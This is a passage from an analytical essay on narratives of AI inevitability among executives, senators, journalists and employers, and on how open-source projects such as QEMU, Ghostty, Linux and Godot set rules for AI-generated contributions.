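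Pérez-Urbina's main example is Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, which promises "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree". Pérez-Urbina notes that Altman wrote that people "can" have this prosperity, but argues that his confident tone makes the possibility look inevitable or highly likely. That is a fair description of how the essay reads, though Altman could reply that he meant "can" literally.

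The study is more useful for showing how much the executives differ. Pérez-Urbina counted statements for and against the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", a name for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, and counted the more central ideas double. Each text's score is its total for minus its total against, per 1,000 words. The weights are a matter of judgement, and Pérez-Urbina uses the scores only as a guide to which texts deserve close reading.

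The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine, but the texts varied very widely. Andreessen's two texts argued almost entirely for it. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily against it, and Suleyman's *Containment for AI* also leaned against it. Amodei's utopian essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and Suleyman's article both mixed great optimism with arguments against the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina found in this combination direct challenges to the idea that technology inevitably drives progress.

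Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays may matter more than their readership would suggest. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of the essays, compares AI companies to governments because the companies have the technical capacity and resources to define what artificial general intelligence is and what it could lead to. Altman can also direct money and staff towards making his own forecast come true.

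### What witnesses told the Senate

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight, at which 21 people testified for about 15 hours in total. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: AI has tremendous potential benefits, AI is inevitable, and American AI companies advance American values.

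William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." His reasons were that companies and researchers have published the algorithms widely and that anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. Both reasons apply to AI that already exists, not to training stronger models.

Leach finds the same idea in Altman's testimony, although Altman never stated it. Altman contrasted building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" with giving people and institutions time to come to grips with AI. Leach calls this a false choice because OpenAI builds the system in both options, which differ only in how it arrives.

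Some experts had asked AI developers to pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach argues that he reached this view through the logic of inevitability, in which industry witnesses present AI as unstoppable, senators come to believe it, and they then give up on laws that would slow AI down.

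Leach's evidence for this is a thematic analysis, in which a researcher groups similar passages of text and names the idea they share. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines and wrote memos about what they had in common. This method can show that witnesses and senators used the same idea, but not that the senators got it from the witnesses.

The order of events doesn't support the idea that senators learned to call AI inevitable from industry witnesses. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", and Dally used the same image two hearings later. The phrase is a cliché, and both men could have picked it up anywhere. Blumenthal had also heard from people outside industry. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, testified at the hearing where he dismissed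 a pause. He may have reached his view by thinking about Congress, where most bills fail.

To show influence, a researcher would need to know what the senators believed before the hearings and how their views changed afterwards, and would ideally compare them with similar legislators who had heard different witnesses. Leach also set out to find ideas that served the industry's framing of the public interest, and gives representative examples without counting them. The paper therefore doesn't show whether most witnesses treated AI as inevitable or only a few.

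Blumenthal still favoured regulation, even if industry witnesses had persuaded him that a pause was unrealistic. The complaint about a gold rush without law enforcers is an argument for enforcement. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing the most advanced models should need a licence, an idea Altman had supported at the first hearing. Leach writes that neither man was willing to consider regulation to slow AI's development, but a licensing body with the power to refuse licences could slow it.

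Leach also points out that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable yet warned that heavy regulation could hold it back. These claims contradict each other if both are about AI in general. But a witness could consistently believe that somebody will build powerful AI regardless and that American rules might affect who builds it. Several witnesses warned about losing ground to other countries, so they may well have meant this. In that case, they thought AI was inevitable somewhere in the world, and Congress still has a good deal to decide about AI in the United States.

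### What newspapers take for granted

Journalists are often accused of helping the industry sell AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies suggesting that coverage as a whole is industry-led and far from dominated by critical voices.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen dispute part of this. They examined coverage of AI in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's launch. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found much fascination with ChatGPT, but also tension and doubt about AI's future. Journalists at all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts and described governments, companies, experts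 and citizens struggling for power over it.

The three newspapers shared an assumption that Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability". Their journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. This is a weaker form of inevitability than the one in Google's video, because it leaves open who will control AI, not just how people will adapt to it. It still leaves out the possibility that people might reject AI.

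Presenting AI as inevitable is different from hyping it. A report that AI will eliminate half the jobs at a call centre doesn't promote AI, but it can treat the outcome as settled just as firmly as a press release would. Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024), in *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, say that both supporters and critics present AI as inevitable. They draw on more than 1,200 items, from company statements to media stories, but don't say how many of them present AI this way.

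Researchers who measure only whether articles are positive or negative would miss the assumption that AI is inevitable. In *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT. The coders recorded benefits, costs, and the language of hype or disappointment, and agreed well with one another. The coverage was generally cautious and focused more on everyday uses of AI than on speculation about the future. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of the morals conveyed by news stories about AI, also reports a cautionary bias in North American coverage. This caution is compatible with what Magalhães and Smit found, since a journalist can worry about AI because it seems unstoppable.

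Vicsek and colleagues also found that articles were more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. This suggests that vendors' views influence the coverage when nobody else questions them. But the type of story could explain some of the difference. A reporter covering a minor product launch may have only the company to quote and nothing bad to report, whereas an investigation of a faulty system is bound to include other people.

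The study by Magalhães and Smit appeared in an issue of the journal *Digital Journalism* devoted to AI hype. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the issue's editorial, describes hype as a "pervasive system". This conflicts with the study less than it seems to, because the editorial uses "hype" broadly to cover newsrooms' working conditions and the technology industry's rhetoric as well as what journalists write. According to a summary by UMass Amherst, another article in the journal argues that news organisations sometimes reinforce narratives of inevitability through their own use of AI as well as their reporting. For example, a newspaper that announces new AI summaries suggests to readers that journalism is moving towards AI, even if its technology correspondent is sceptical.

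Magalhães concludes that journalists who presented AI as inevitable "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech". This is his judgement, as he and Smit did not measure how the coverage affected readers. He thinks journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. He also grants that technology companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid. If so, a journalist who reports that AI is hard to avoid is doing the job properly, as long as the article explains that companies made it so.

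### AI switched on by default

Microsoft gave AI to millions of people without having to persuade them. In late 2024 and early 2025, it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Microsoft 365 subscriptions that households buy for Word and Excel, and raised the price. In Australia, the annual plan for one person went from A$109 to A$159.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could either accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which had no Copilot and cost the same as before, but the regulator said that they saw this option only once they had started to cancel. The following month Microsoft apologised, admitted that it could have been clearer and offered refunds to people who switched.

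If the regulator's account is right, Microsoft presented AI as settled without making any forecast about technology. Subscribers only had to believe that the old product no longer existed, and many would have had no reason to doubt it.

Turning AI on by default can also make it look more popular than it is. Suppose a company adds an assistant to a million subscriptions and 100,000 people use it. The company can truthfully announce that a million customers have AI, and a customer who ignores the assistant may conclude that almost everyone else uses it. Dash argues that bundling accounts for much of AI's apparent adoption. A company may do all this in good faith. Spell-checkers also come switched on, and most people would never have found them in a menu. A default becomes hard to defend when the company hides the option to decline it, which is what the Australian regulator alleged.

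### Memos that require AI

Employers have more power than vendors, because an employee who refuses to use AI may lose a promotion or a job. In his memo at Shopify, Lütke added AI use to performance reviews and required teams to show why AI could not do the work before they asked for more staff. He published the memo in April 2025, after hearing that someone was leaking it.

Three weeks later, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that it would be "AI-first". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. It would consider AI use in hiring and performance reviews, and a team could add staff only if it could not automate more of its work. "It's not a question of if or when," he wrote. "It's happening now." He added that when a change is this big, "the worst thing you can do is wait".

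In his memo, von Ahn moves from a prediction to advice and then to an order. His prediction that AI would change how people work was reasonable, but he chose to replace Duolingo's contractors and to do it that spring, and neither decision followed from the prediction.

Von Ahn's memo angered many Duolingo users, and in May he wrote on LinkedIn that he had not made himself clear. "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do," he said, adding that the company was hiring as fast as before. He still wanted employees to learn to use AI. Within a month, he had backed away from what the memo seemed to mean for jobs without changing his view of the technology. Although he had no control over whether AI would keep improving, he could decide how to staff Duolingo, and his users' anger seems to have affected how he talked about staffing.

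Both chief executives addressed their staff in memos that the public could also read. The memos may have appealed to investors, and both companies sell products with AI features, so it is difficult to separate instructions to employees from advertising.

### Sincere forecasts and calls to slow down

Vendors may call AI inevitable because they believe it. They see new models before anyone else does, and AI has improved fast enough to make confident forecasts look sensible. Nothing in the essays or the Senate testimony proves that vendors are using a sales trick, telling customers they have no choice while knowing that they do.

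Much AI advertising makes no claim about the future. In the videos that Zhu and colleagues studied, "Democratise AI" was nearly three times as common as "Fearmongering". Microsoft advertised GitHub Copilot as a way to "rediscover the joy and creativity of coding". In 11 of the 53 videos, the company concentrated on what the product did, and a few of these hardly mentioned AI. A programmer who buys Copilot to avoid writing routine code is not giving in to a claim of inevitability, and can cancel if the product disappoints.

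The industry's message became harder to describe as uniform in 2026. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were not speaking for their employers, but in September Amodei also called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed him.

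Amodei set out the details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law requiring the leading AI companies to assess risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

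Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposed waiting period between powerful models makes sense only if AI keeps improving. But he treats the speed of development as something governments can control, which conflicts with the claim that restraint is futile. A company in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier would probably take a similar position.

The message also depends on the audience. Anthropic advertises its chatbot Claude to customers as useful and asks legislators for the power to stop dangerous training. These positions are consistent, but someone who sees only the advertisements will get a very different idea of what AI companies think from someone who hears only about the calls for a slowdown.

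Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can usually afford inspections and paperwork more easily than their smaller rivals. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which would be a strange thing for the company to request if its only aim were to sell more AI. Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit, the plan would still contradict the claim that nobody can slow AI down.

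## What software projects have decided about AI-generated contributions

Open-source maintainers decide what goes into their own software, even though they cannot control how fast companies train new models. The earliest AI policies in RedMonk's survey date from 2023. Projects have since adopted very different rules, and several have already changed theirs.

### Five types of rule

Most policies combine two or more of the rules below. Four of the quotations come from policies that Hora and Robbes collected. The tldraw quotation comes from *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), which compared the rules of 67 projects.

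| Type of rule | Project | In its maintainers' words |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Aseprite, an image editor | "We're not going to merge code generated by AI" |
| Permission with disclosure | Biome, a tool for checking code | "it must be disclosed in the pull request" |
| Permission with human responsibility | Keras, a machine-learning library | Responsibility "rests entirely with the human author" |
| Limits on who may submit | tldraw, an online whiteboard | "not accepting pull requests from external contributors" |
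| No special rule | Cypress, a testing tool | "We do not restrict or require disclosure of AI usage" |

Some bans cover much more than others. The 2025 policy of QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, banned AI output in patches but still let contributors use AI for research or debugging. Open Source Says No records that the maintainer of stb, a set of small code libraries, refuses even bug reports analysed with AI. RedMonk found that strict projects often make exceptions for documentation and translations.

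Many projects want contributors both to disclose AI use to reviewers and to take responsibility for their changes, but a project can adopt one rule without the other. ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies*, a set of four ready-made policies, includes one called "Human Responsible" that forbids notes disclosing AI use, presumably because contributors who vouch for every line shouldn't be able to blame a tool when something breaks. CloudNativePG's maintainers, who develop a database tool, likewise write that "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer".

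Limiting who may submit lets maintainers reduce the number of pull requests without having to detect AI. Jaeger, a monitoring tool, caps how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. These limits do less for security. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* points out that the malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts the projects already trusted.

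Projects with no special rule for AI still apply their ordinary rules to AI-generated contributions. At curl, a tool for transferring data, obligations on licensing and quality apply "independent if AI is used or not". The Linux Foundation, which supports many large projects, writes in *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* that reviewers should treat AI-generated code "no differently", but it asks contributors to check that the AI tool's terms don't conflict with the project's licence.

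### How many projects ban AI

Researchers and volunteers have counted policies in at least four ways:

| Count | How it found projects | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | An analyst's own search, plus readers' tips | 87 organisations, 72 of them with formal policies |
| Yang and colleagues | 37 from the 800 most-starred GitHub repositories, and 30 more by following links | 40 mainly set conditions on AI, 14 mainly prohibited it, 13 relied on general quality rules |
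| Hora and Robbes | The 1,000 most-starred active GitHub repositories | 118 policies, of which 60 welcomed AI, 32 permitted it and 26 discouraged it |
| Open Source Says No | Public suggestions, with an automated check of each | 22 bans on November 11, 2026 |

Later in November, reports gave totals of 24 bans, 191 restrictions and 6 permissions for all 221 projects in the Open Source Says No catalogue. These figures make open source look far more hostile to AI than Hora and Robbes's findings do, since 78% of the policies they found allow it. Much of the difference probably comes from labelling. Hora and Robbes count a project as permissive if it accepts AI-written code that the contributor discloses, but the same rule could reasonably count as a restriction in the catalogue.

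None of the four counts estimates what share of all open-source projects ban AI. RedMonk's analyst started with 32 organisations and added more as readers wrote in, reaching a total that the survey's page gives as both 86 and 87. The analyst described the result as "just the ones I could find", and a project with a controversial policy is easier to find than one that has never discussed AI. Yang and colleagues followed links from the discussions in which projects wrote their rules, so they were more likely to reach projects that others cite. They warn against using their figures to estimate how common each approach is.

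Hora and Robbes come closest, because they started from a defined group of 1,000 repositories, of which about 12% had an AI policy and fewer than 3% discouraged AI. But the typical project with a policy was popular, with about 40,000 stars and 373 contributors. Someone who maintains a small program alone and rarely hears from strangers has little reason to write a policy. Hora and Robbes also searched mainly for particular files, so they could have missed rules kept elsewhere. Maintainers without a policy can also still turn down AI-written code.

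Their categories are also broader than they sound. The 26 policies that "discourage" AI include both absolute bans and the policy of the social network Mastodon, whose developers write that they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. Hora and Robbes report that 51% of policies require disclosure, yet one of their examples is Electron, a toolkit for building apps, whose maintainers only "encourage" it. In Yang and colleagues' study, a milder category included stricter rules. Of the projects that mainly set conditions, 43% also excluded something outright, such as pull requests generated entirely by AI.

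All these figures go out of date quickly. Yang and colleagues read policies as they stood in February 2026. In November, Open Source Says No still listed QEMU among the projects with bans, after a check in October. QEMU had changed its rule by early December.

### Why maintainers restrict AI

RedMonk rated how strongly each policy emphasised quality, copyright and ethics, and concluded that most policies focused more on reviewers' workload and code quality than on legal concerns. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but they help show how the policies may change, because better models would weaken some reasons for restricting AI much more than others.

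Of the reasons for restricting AI-generated contributions, poor code quality is the most likely to disappear. Developers of the security-testing tool Metasploit complained of AI-assisted submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". A model that reliably wrote working code would remove that complaint, but one that improved only at looking convincing would make the problem worse, because reviewers could no longer reject bad patches at a glance.

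The time maintainers spend on review is harder to predict. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a tool for customising the command line, write that "review is the bottleneck. Not code generation." As a hypothetical example, suppose a volunteer gets ten pull requests a week and spends an hour on each. If better models halve the review time per request but triple the number of requests, the volunteer needs fifteen hours a week instead of ten, and the backlog grows even though each change is better.

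*Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026), by a QEMU developer, describes a sharp rise in the project's bug reports from about March 2026, around when models became much better at diagnosing security problems. One person filed 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes. Another report used nearly 4,000 words and a test program to show that QEMU could shut down if somebody tampered with the data it was receiving. Bennée still found it hard to tell whether the bug was critical, and thought an expert would have to look at it.

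AI may also reduce the work of reviewing code by doing some of it. The Linux kernel project already uses AI from Meta for code review, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. If maintainers come to trust such reviews, the work of reviewing could become a much weaker reason to restrict AI. Someone would still have to decide whether a new feature is worth maintaining.

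Even a flawless patch can carry copyright risk. Contributors to many projects sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. QEMU's developers argued in 2025 that people could not honestly sign it for AI output, whose legal status was "ill-defined with no generally accepted, settled legal foundation". At NetBSD, an operating system project, AI-generated code is "presumed to be tainted". NetBSD's licence lets people reuse its code with few conditions, so the project has a particular reason to worry that a model might reproduce code from a project with stricter terms. Better programming ability in AI models would not settle the copyright question, but courts or legislators could, or a vendor could train a model only on code with suitable licences.

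Better models would do even less for a project that needs to train newcomers. Godot Engine's maintainers, like Zig's, see review partly as a way to train future colleagues, and they object in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* that "LLMs can't learn from specific feedback". Future models may learn from a reviewer's comments, but Godot would still be short of people. Good models can also remove the easy tasks people used to learn on. According to RedMonk, Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, used to label simple problems as a "good first issue" for ambitious beginners, but now he gets a flood of poor AI-generated patches within a day.

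Ethical objections depend on what exactly people object to. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, partly because of the environmental impact of training models, and more efficient training could answer that. But Michał Górny, who proposed the ban, also said that Gentoo users appreciated an approach in which "humans matter more than 'productivity'". Someone who values software because people made it has no reason to change their mind when a machine gets better at making it. (Górny also called the ban "a good PR move", so principle was not the only attraction.)

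### QEMU: a ban that lasted eighteen months

QEMU's developers banned AI-generated contributions in June 2025. Under the patch that added the rule, the project would "DECLINE any contributions" that maintainers believed contained or derived from AI-generated content. The proposer suggested in the cover letter that the legal uncertainty around such content might have shrunk "a few years down the line", and that the project could then revisit the policy.

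The first proposal to loosen QEMU's policy, made three months later, was to exempt mechanical changes that involved little creativity. That autumn Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU developer, set out how contributors could ask for an exception. They had to explain what they wanted to use AI for and agree with the project on why they could credibly sign the certificate of origin in that case. He added that exceptions did not "solve the AI copyright problem" and only recorded that QEMU was comfortable with a reasonable person's argument.

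In May 2026 Bonzini proposed that QEMU allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*. In a message to QEMU's mailing list, which grahamperrin quoted on a forum, Bonzini explained that a blanket ban had been easy to maintain while AI output was rarely usable on its own, but had become "harder to justify" as the tools improved.

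QEMU replaced the ban in December, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Contributors may now submit AI-generated code if they mark it with an "AI-used-for:" label and take responsibility for it. They must still write their own messages to maintainers but may use AI to correct the grammar. The developers
have put off a decision on large changes because they could not agree.

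QEMU banned AI-generated code mainly for legal reasons, but it relaxed the ban largely because the tools had become more useful. In October 2026, a critic of AI in Linux could still fairly write that the legal position was not settled. QEMU had lost almost nothing by refusing AI code when the code was useless, but by 2026 refusing it meant turning down working fixes. Improvements in AI models can therefore lead a project to end a ban even when its original objection is unresolved.

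### Ghostty: stricter rules from people who use AI

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, began in August 2025 by requiring contributors to disclose "any kind of AI assistance" in their pull requests.

By January 2026 he had decided this was not enough. According to RedMonk, he wrote that maintainers' morale was at an all-time low and that he sympathised with projects that banned AI altogether. Later that month he restricted AI-generated contributions to maintainers and to problems the project had already agreed to fix. Anyone who submitted bad AI-generated code would face a permanent ban. "This is not an anti-AI stance," he wrote. "This is an anti-idiot stance." Many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day.

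The 2026 policy that Hora and Robbes reproduce requires contributors to name the AI tool they used and say how much it did. They must also be able to explain their changes without AI's help. They may use AI to write bug reports, but must check and trim the text themselves because AI tends to be wordy.

Hashimoto has also helped create Vouch, a system in which newcomers may need an existing participant to vouch for them before they can take part. Permission to contribute depends on that trust and no longer on how the person wrote the code.

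Ghostty shows that a project's rules may not reflect its maintainers' attitudes to AI. People who like AI can still refuse to deal with other people's AI-generated contributions. The Open Source Says No catalogue includes an even odder case, a popular list of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude. Its maintainer bars pull requests made with AI assistance, citing the number of pull requests coming in.

Steve Ruiz, the founder of tldraw, found that he was partly to blame for the bad AI-generated contributions to his project. He had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to turn hasty notes into descriptions of problems to fix, and some of these descriptions were wrong. Contributors then gave the descriptions to their own AI tools and sent him the results, "with AI doing both sides of the work". In January 2026 he began automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders, as a temporary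 measure until GitHub offered better ways to manage them.

### Linux: a named human, and an argument over labels

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, allows AI-generated code with conditions, whereas QEMU originally banned it. The kernel's maintainers discussed AI at their 2025 summit, and the resulting document shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

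The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits AI-generated code to review all of it, check that it complies with the kernel's licence and add a "Signed-off-by" line with their own name. AI agents may not add this line, because "only humans can legally certify" the certificate of origin. Contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI they used.

Most of the disagreement was about the tag. In July Christian Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming particular models gave their makers "free advertising". Another kernel developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the requirement, saying that not everyone followed it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman answered the first complaint with "Then let's move to get people to follow it." He wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that if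 he asked people about AI and they lied, "that's on them". He already found the tag useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel.

On October 8, 2026, the maintainers' summit in Prague dropped the tag. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report of the summit saying that maintainers still want contributors to explain how a patch was made, but in the cover letter, the note sent with a set of patches, rather than in the permanent change history. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstates the change.

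LPAR objects that people will no longer be able to tell which parts of Linux a machine wrote. Purely AI-generated work cannot be copyrighted in the United States, and the Copyright Office asks applicants to identify the parts that AI produced. LPAR concludes that nobody will be able to enforce the kernel's licence there, so companies will be free to keep their modified versions secret. The worry about records is reasonable, but the conclusion goes too far. The decades of kernel code that people wrote before these tools existed keep their copyright even when newer patches lack a tag. The cover letters should also remain in the mailing list's public archive, although searching them would be slow.

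A patch by Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, shows how human responsibility works in practice. In October he used Claude Code to try to fix an old slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. The AI wrote the code, tests and first documentation under his direction, and he measured the results himself. The change made the operation 23 times faster in an artificial benchmark, though he expected a much smaller gain in real use. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order, and Torvalds handed the work to a developer who had worked on the problem before. The process took several experts' time, even though Torvalds was responsible for the patch and knew Linux as well as anyone.

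### Godot: code by people, for the sake of people

Godot's maintainers announced their rules on June 30, 2026, after discussing them with the board for several months. The rules require that people write all substantial code, and they ban AI-generated text from conversations between people. The maintainers wrote that volunteers who review a pull request "do not want to talk to a machine", and called this "a basic principle of respect". Contributors may still use machine translation if they wrote the original themselves. Anyone who lets an AI agent submit code on its own already faces an automatic ban.

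Another new rule, which does not mention AI, requires new contributors (people with three or fewer merged pull requests) to get explicit permission before proposing a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. They are supposed to start with bug fixes and documentation, and get to know the maintainers that way. The rule would help with the backlog even if nobody could recognise AI-written code, and it would still make sense if every submission came from a person.

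Godot's maintainers said they would stay conservative but re-evaluate the policy as the tools changed. Their reasons make a reversal like QEMU's less likely. QEMU's developers wanted to be sure of their code's origin, so they could allow AI gradually where they thought the risk was low. Godot's maintainers want new people to join them, and a small AI-written fix takes away a task that a newcomer could have started with.

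Other projects have moved both toward and away from allowing AI. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, was undecided at the start of 2026, but in August its developers chose to allow AI while holding contributors accountable (vmorecloud, *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*, 2026). In November, Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, replaced a total ban with a policy of reducing AI-generated code, with exceptions where necessary (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026). A contributor to the mapping program QGIS has proposed replacing its AI policy with a strict "NOT ALLOWED" (nyalldawson, *Add QEP428*).

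Someone who thinks AI is inevitable could cite QEMU and Libreboot, where sceptics gave way as the technology improved. These cases are evidence of pressure on bans, but weaker evidence that projects will end up accepting whatever AI produces. Both projects kept limits on it, and Ghostty became stricter while the models were improving.

### The case against bans, and the maintainers' reply

Critics say that bans can't be enforced. RedMonk expects detection to go from difficult to "functionally impossible" as AI-written code comes to resemble human-written code. During the argument over tags on the Linux kernel mailing list, a developer wrote that "there is no definite proof", however suspicious a patch looks. A ban may therefore exclude honest people who use AI carefully while admitting those who lie about it.

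The difficulty of enforcing a ban is a serious problem, but disclosure rules are just as hard to enforce. In May 2025 curl added a box for people to tick if they had used AI to find a security problem. It didn't help, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports of security problems. Rejecting bans because enforcement is imperfect would mean rejecting most of the alternatives too.

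Supporters of bans also have aims beyond catching violators. Jordan Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, argues that the point of such policies is "shaping social norms". GNOME is a desktop for Linux, and many of its contributors presumably care what the others think of them. A contributor who knows that colleagues disapprove of AI-written patches may not send one, even if nobody would find out. Social pressure could plausibly influence people who want to stay in the project, but it is unlikely to deter a stranger who sends the same patch to many projects and never reads the replies.

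Bans can also exclude useful work. Joshua Rogers used AI-assisted tools to find a long list of possible faults in curl, which led to fixes for fifty real bugs. He could not have reported them under a rule as strict as stb's. The case for a ban is stronger for patches than for bug reports. Ruiz asks why, if writing the code is the easy part, he would "want someone else to write it". A maintainer can give the same problem to the same model without having to talk to a stranger. But somebody has to discover the problem first, as Rogers did for curl. QEMU's original ban took account of this by allowing AI for analysis and debugging.

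The most common objection to bans on principle is that they judge the tool instead of the result. Torvalds compared banning AI to banning text editors and called such rules "UTTERLY STUPID". He only expects kernel developers to "understand what they are doing". *What should an AI policy actually govern?* (Brooks, 2026) argues for human accountability over bans on particular tools. Brooks writes for Red Hat, which sells AI products as well as Linux, but many volunteers with no commercial interest agree with him.

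Maintainers can reply that judging the result takes the most effort. In an invented example, a maintainer has time to review ten pull requests a week and receives twenty, ten written by people and ten by AI. Five of the human-written ones are good enough to merge, but only one of the AI-written ones is. A ban on AI-written code, though crude, would let the maintainer review all ten human-written requests and merge five, while reviewing ten chosen at random from the twenty would yield three on average.

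By the same calculation, that reply would stop working if 70% of the AI-written pull requests were good enough. Reviewing ten at random would then yield six merges, and the project would lose one good change a week under the ban. Even at the lower figure, a disclosure rule would let the maintainer review AI-written patches last and still accept an exceptional one, as long as contributors were honest about using AI.

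The calculation matters only to maintainers who treat AI use as a sign of poor quality. Others care how the code was made, regardless of its quality. When Godot's maintainers review a newcomer's first patch, they are in much the same position as a teacher marking an essay, who cares whether the student wrote it because the essay is meant to teach the student. Torvalds is closer to a publisher, who might not care whether an author used a ghostwriter. He can draw on experienced developers who already understand the kernel, whereas Godot is still trying to find enough reviewers.

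## How one organisation's rule can change what others accept

Outsiders who hear about a software project's rule may change their minds about what is normal, or about what they can say without looking foolish. People often call this moving the Overton window, though the phrase originally had a narrower meaning.

### The Overton window in politics and in software

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Potential donors wanted to know why they should fund an organisation that could not pass laws. According to the Mackinac Center, Overton answered in the mid-1990s that politicians can only pass laws within a narrow range of ideas, limited by what is popular, and that a think tank can change that range.

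Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue from the least government intervention to the most. For education, the list runs from no government role to compulsory attendance at federally controlled schools. Lehman (2009), then president of the Mackinac Center, describes the Overton window as the range of neighbouring policies that politicians can support fairly safely. He adds that politicians seldom move it themselves, because policy change generally follows political change, which follows social change. The Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025) gives the example of Candace Lightner, who founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980. After decades of campaigning by the group, a politician who proposed weaker drink-driving laws would be wildly unpopular.

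Writers now apply the phrase "Overton window" to men's shoes, heated car seats and AI, and it loses much of its original meaning. The original window can be tested, at least in principle, because politicians who go outside it lose votes. Software maintainers don't usually depend on the public's votes, so Zig's maintainers can keep an unpopular ban for as long as they are willing to lose the contributors who dislike it.

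AI rules can't all be ranked from lenient to strict. Two projects may both allow AI use, but one may require contributors to disclose it and the other may forbid them to mention it. Neither rule is clearly stricter. What counts as acceptable also differs between groups. A ban that sounds absurd at a company selling AI coding tools may be ordinary among Zig's contributors. The Overton window describes what people can safely support in public, so it can move without anyone liking AI more or using it less.

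The original theory allows for software projects to shape norms. The Mackinac Center lists workplaces and voluntary associations among the institutions that establish norms, and many open-source projects have features of both. The center also treats inevitability as something campaigners can produce. It says that if its work succeeds, an idea that was politically impossible becomes "something that is inevitable".

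### Four routes from a rule to outside opinion

A rule could influence outsiders by at least four routes, each of which should leave different evidence.

| Route | How it works | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling approval | Outsiders take the rule as a sign of what respected programmers think | People who hear of the rule change their estimates of what other programmers approve of, especially if they admire the project |
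| Supplying wording | Maintainers who want a rule copy an existing one | The same sentences appear in several policies, and the copies have later dates |
| Making refusal respectable | People who already disliked AI can point to a well-known project | More people object under their own names, while anonymous polls show no more dislike than before |
| Forcing an argument | The rule starts a dispute, and outsiders hear the reasons and see who is on each side | Discussion increases, and opinions may move towards the rule or away from it |

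Permissive rules can work in the same ways. A programmer who hides her use of AI might start admitting it after learning that Linux accepts AI-written code.

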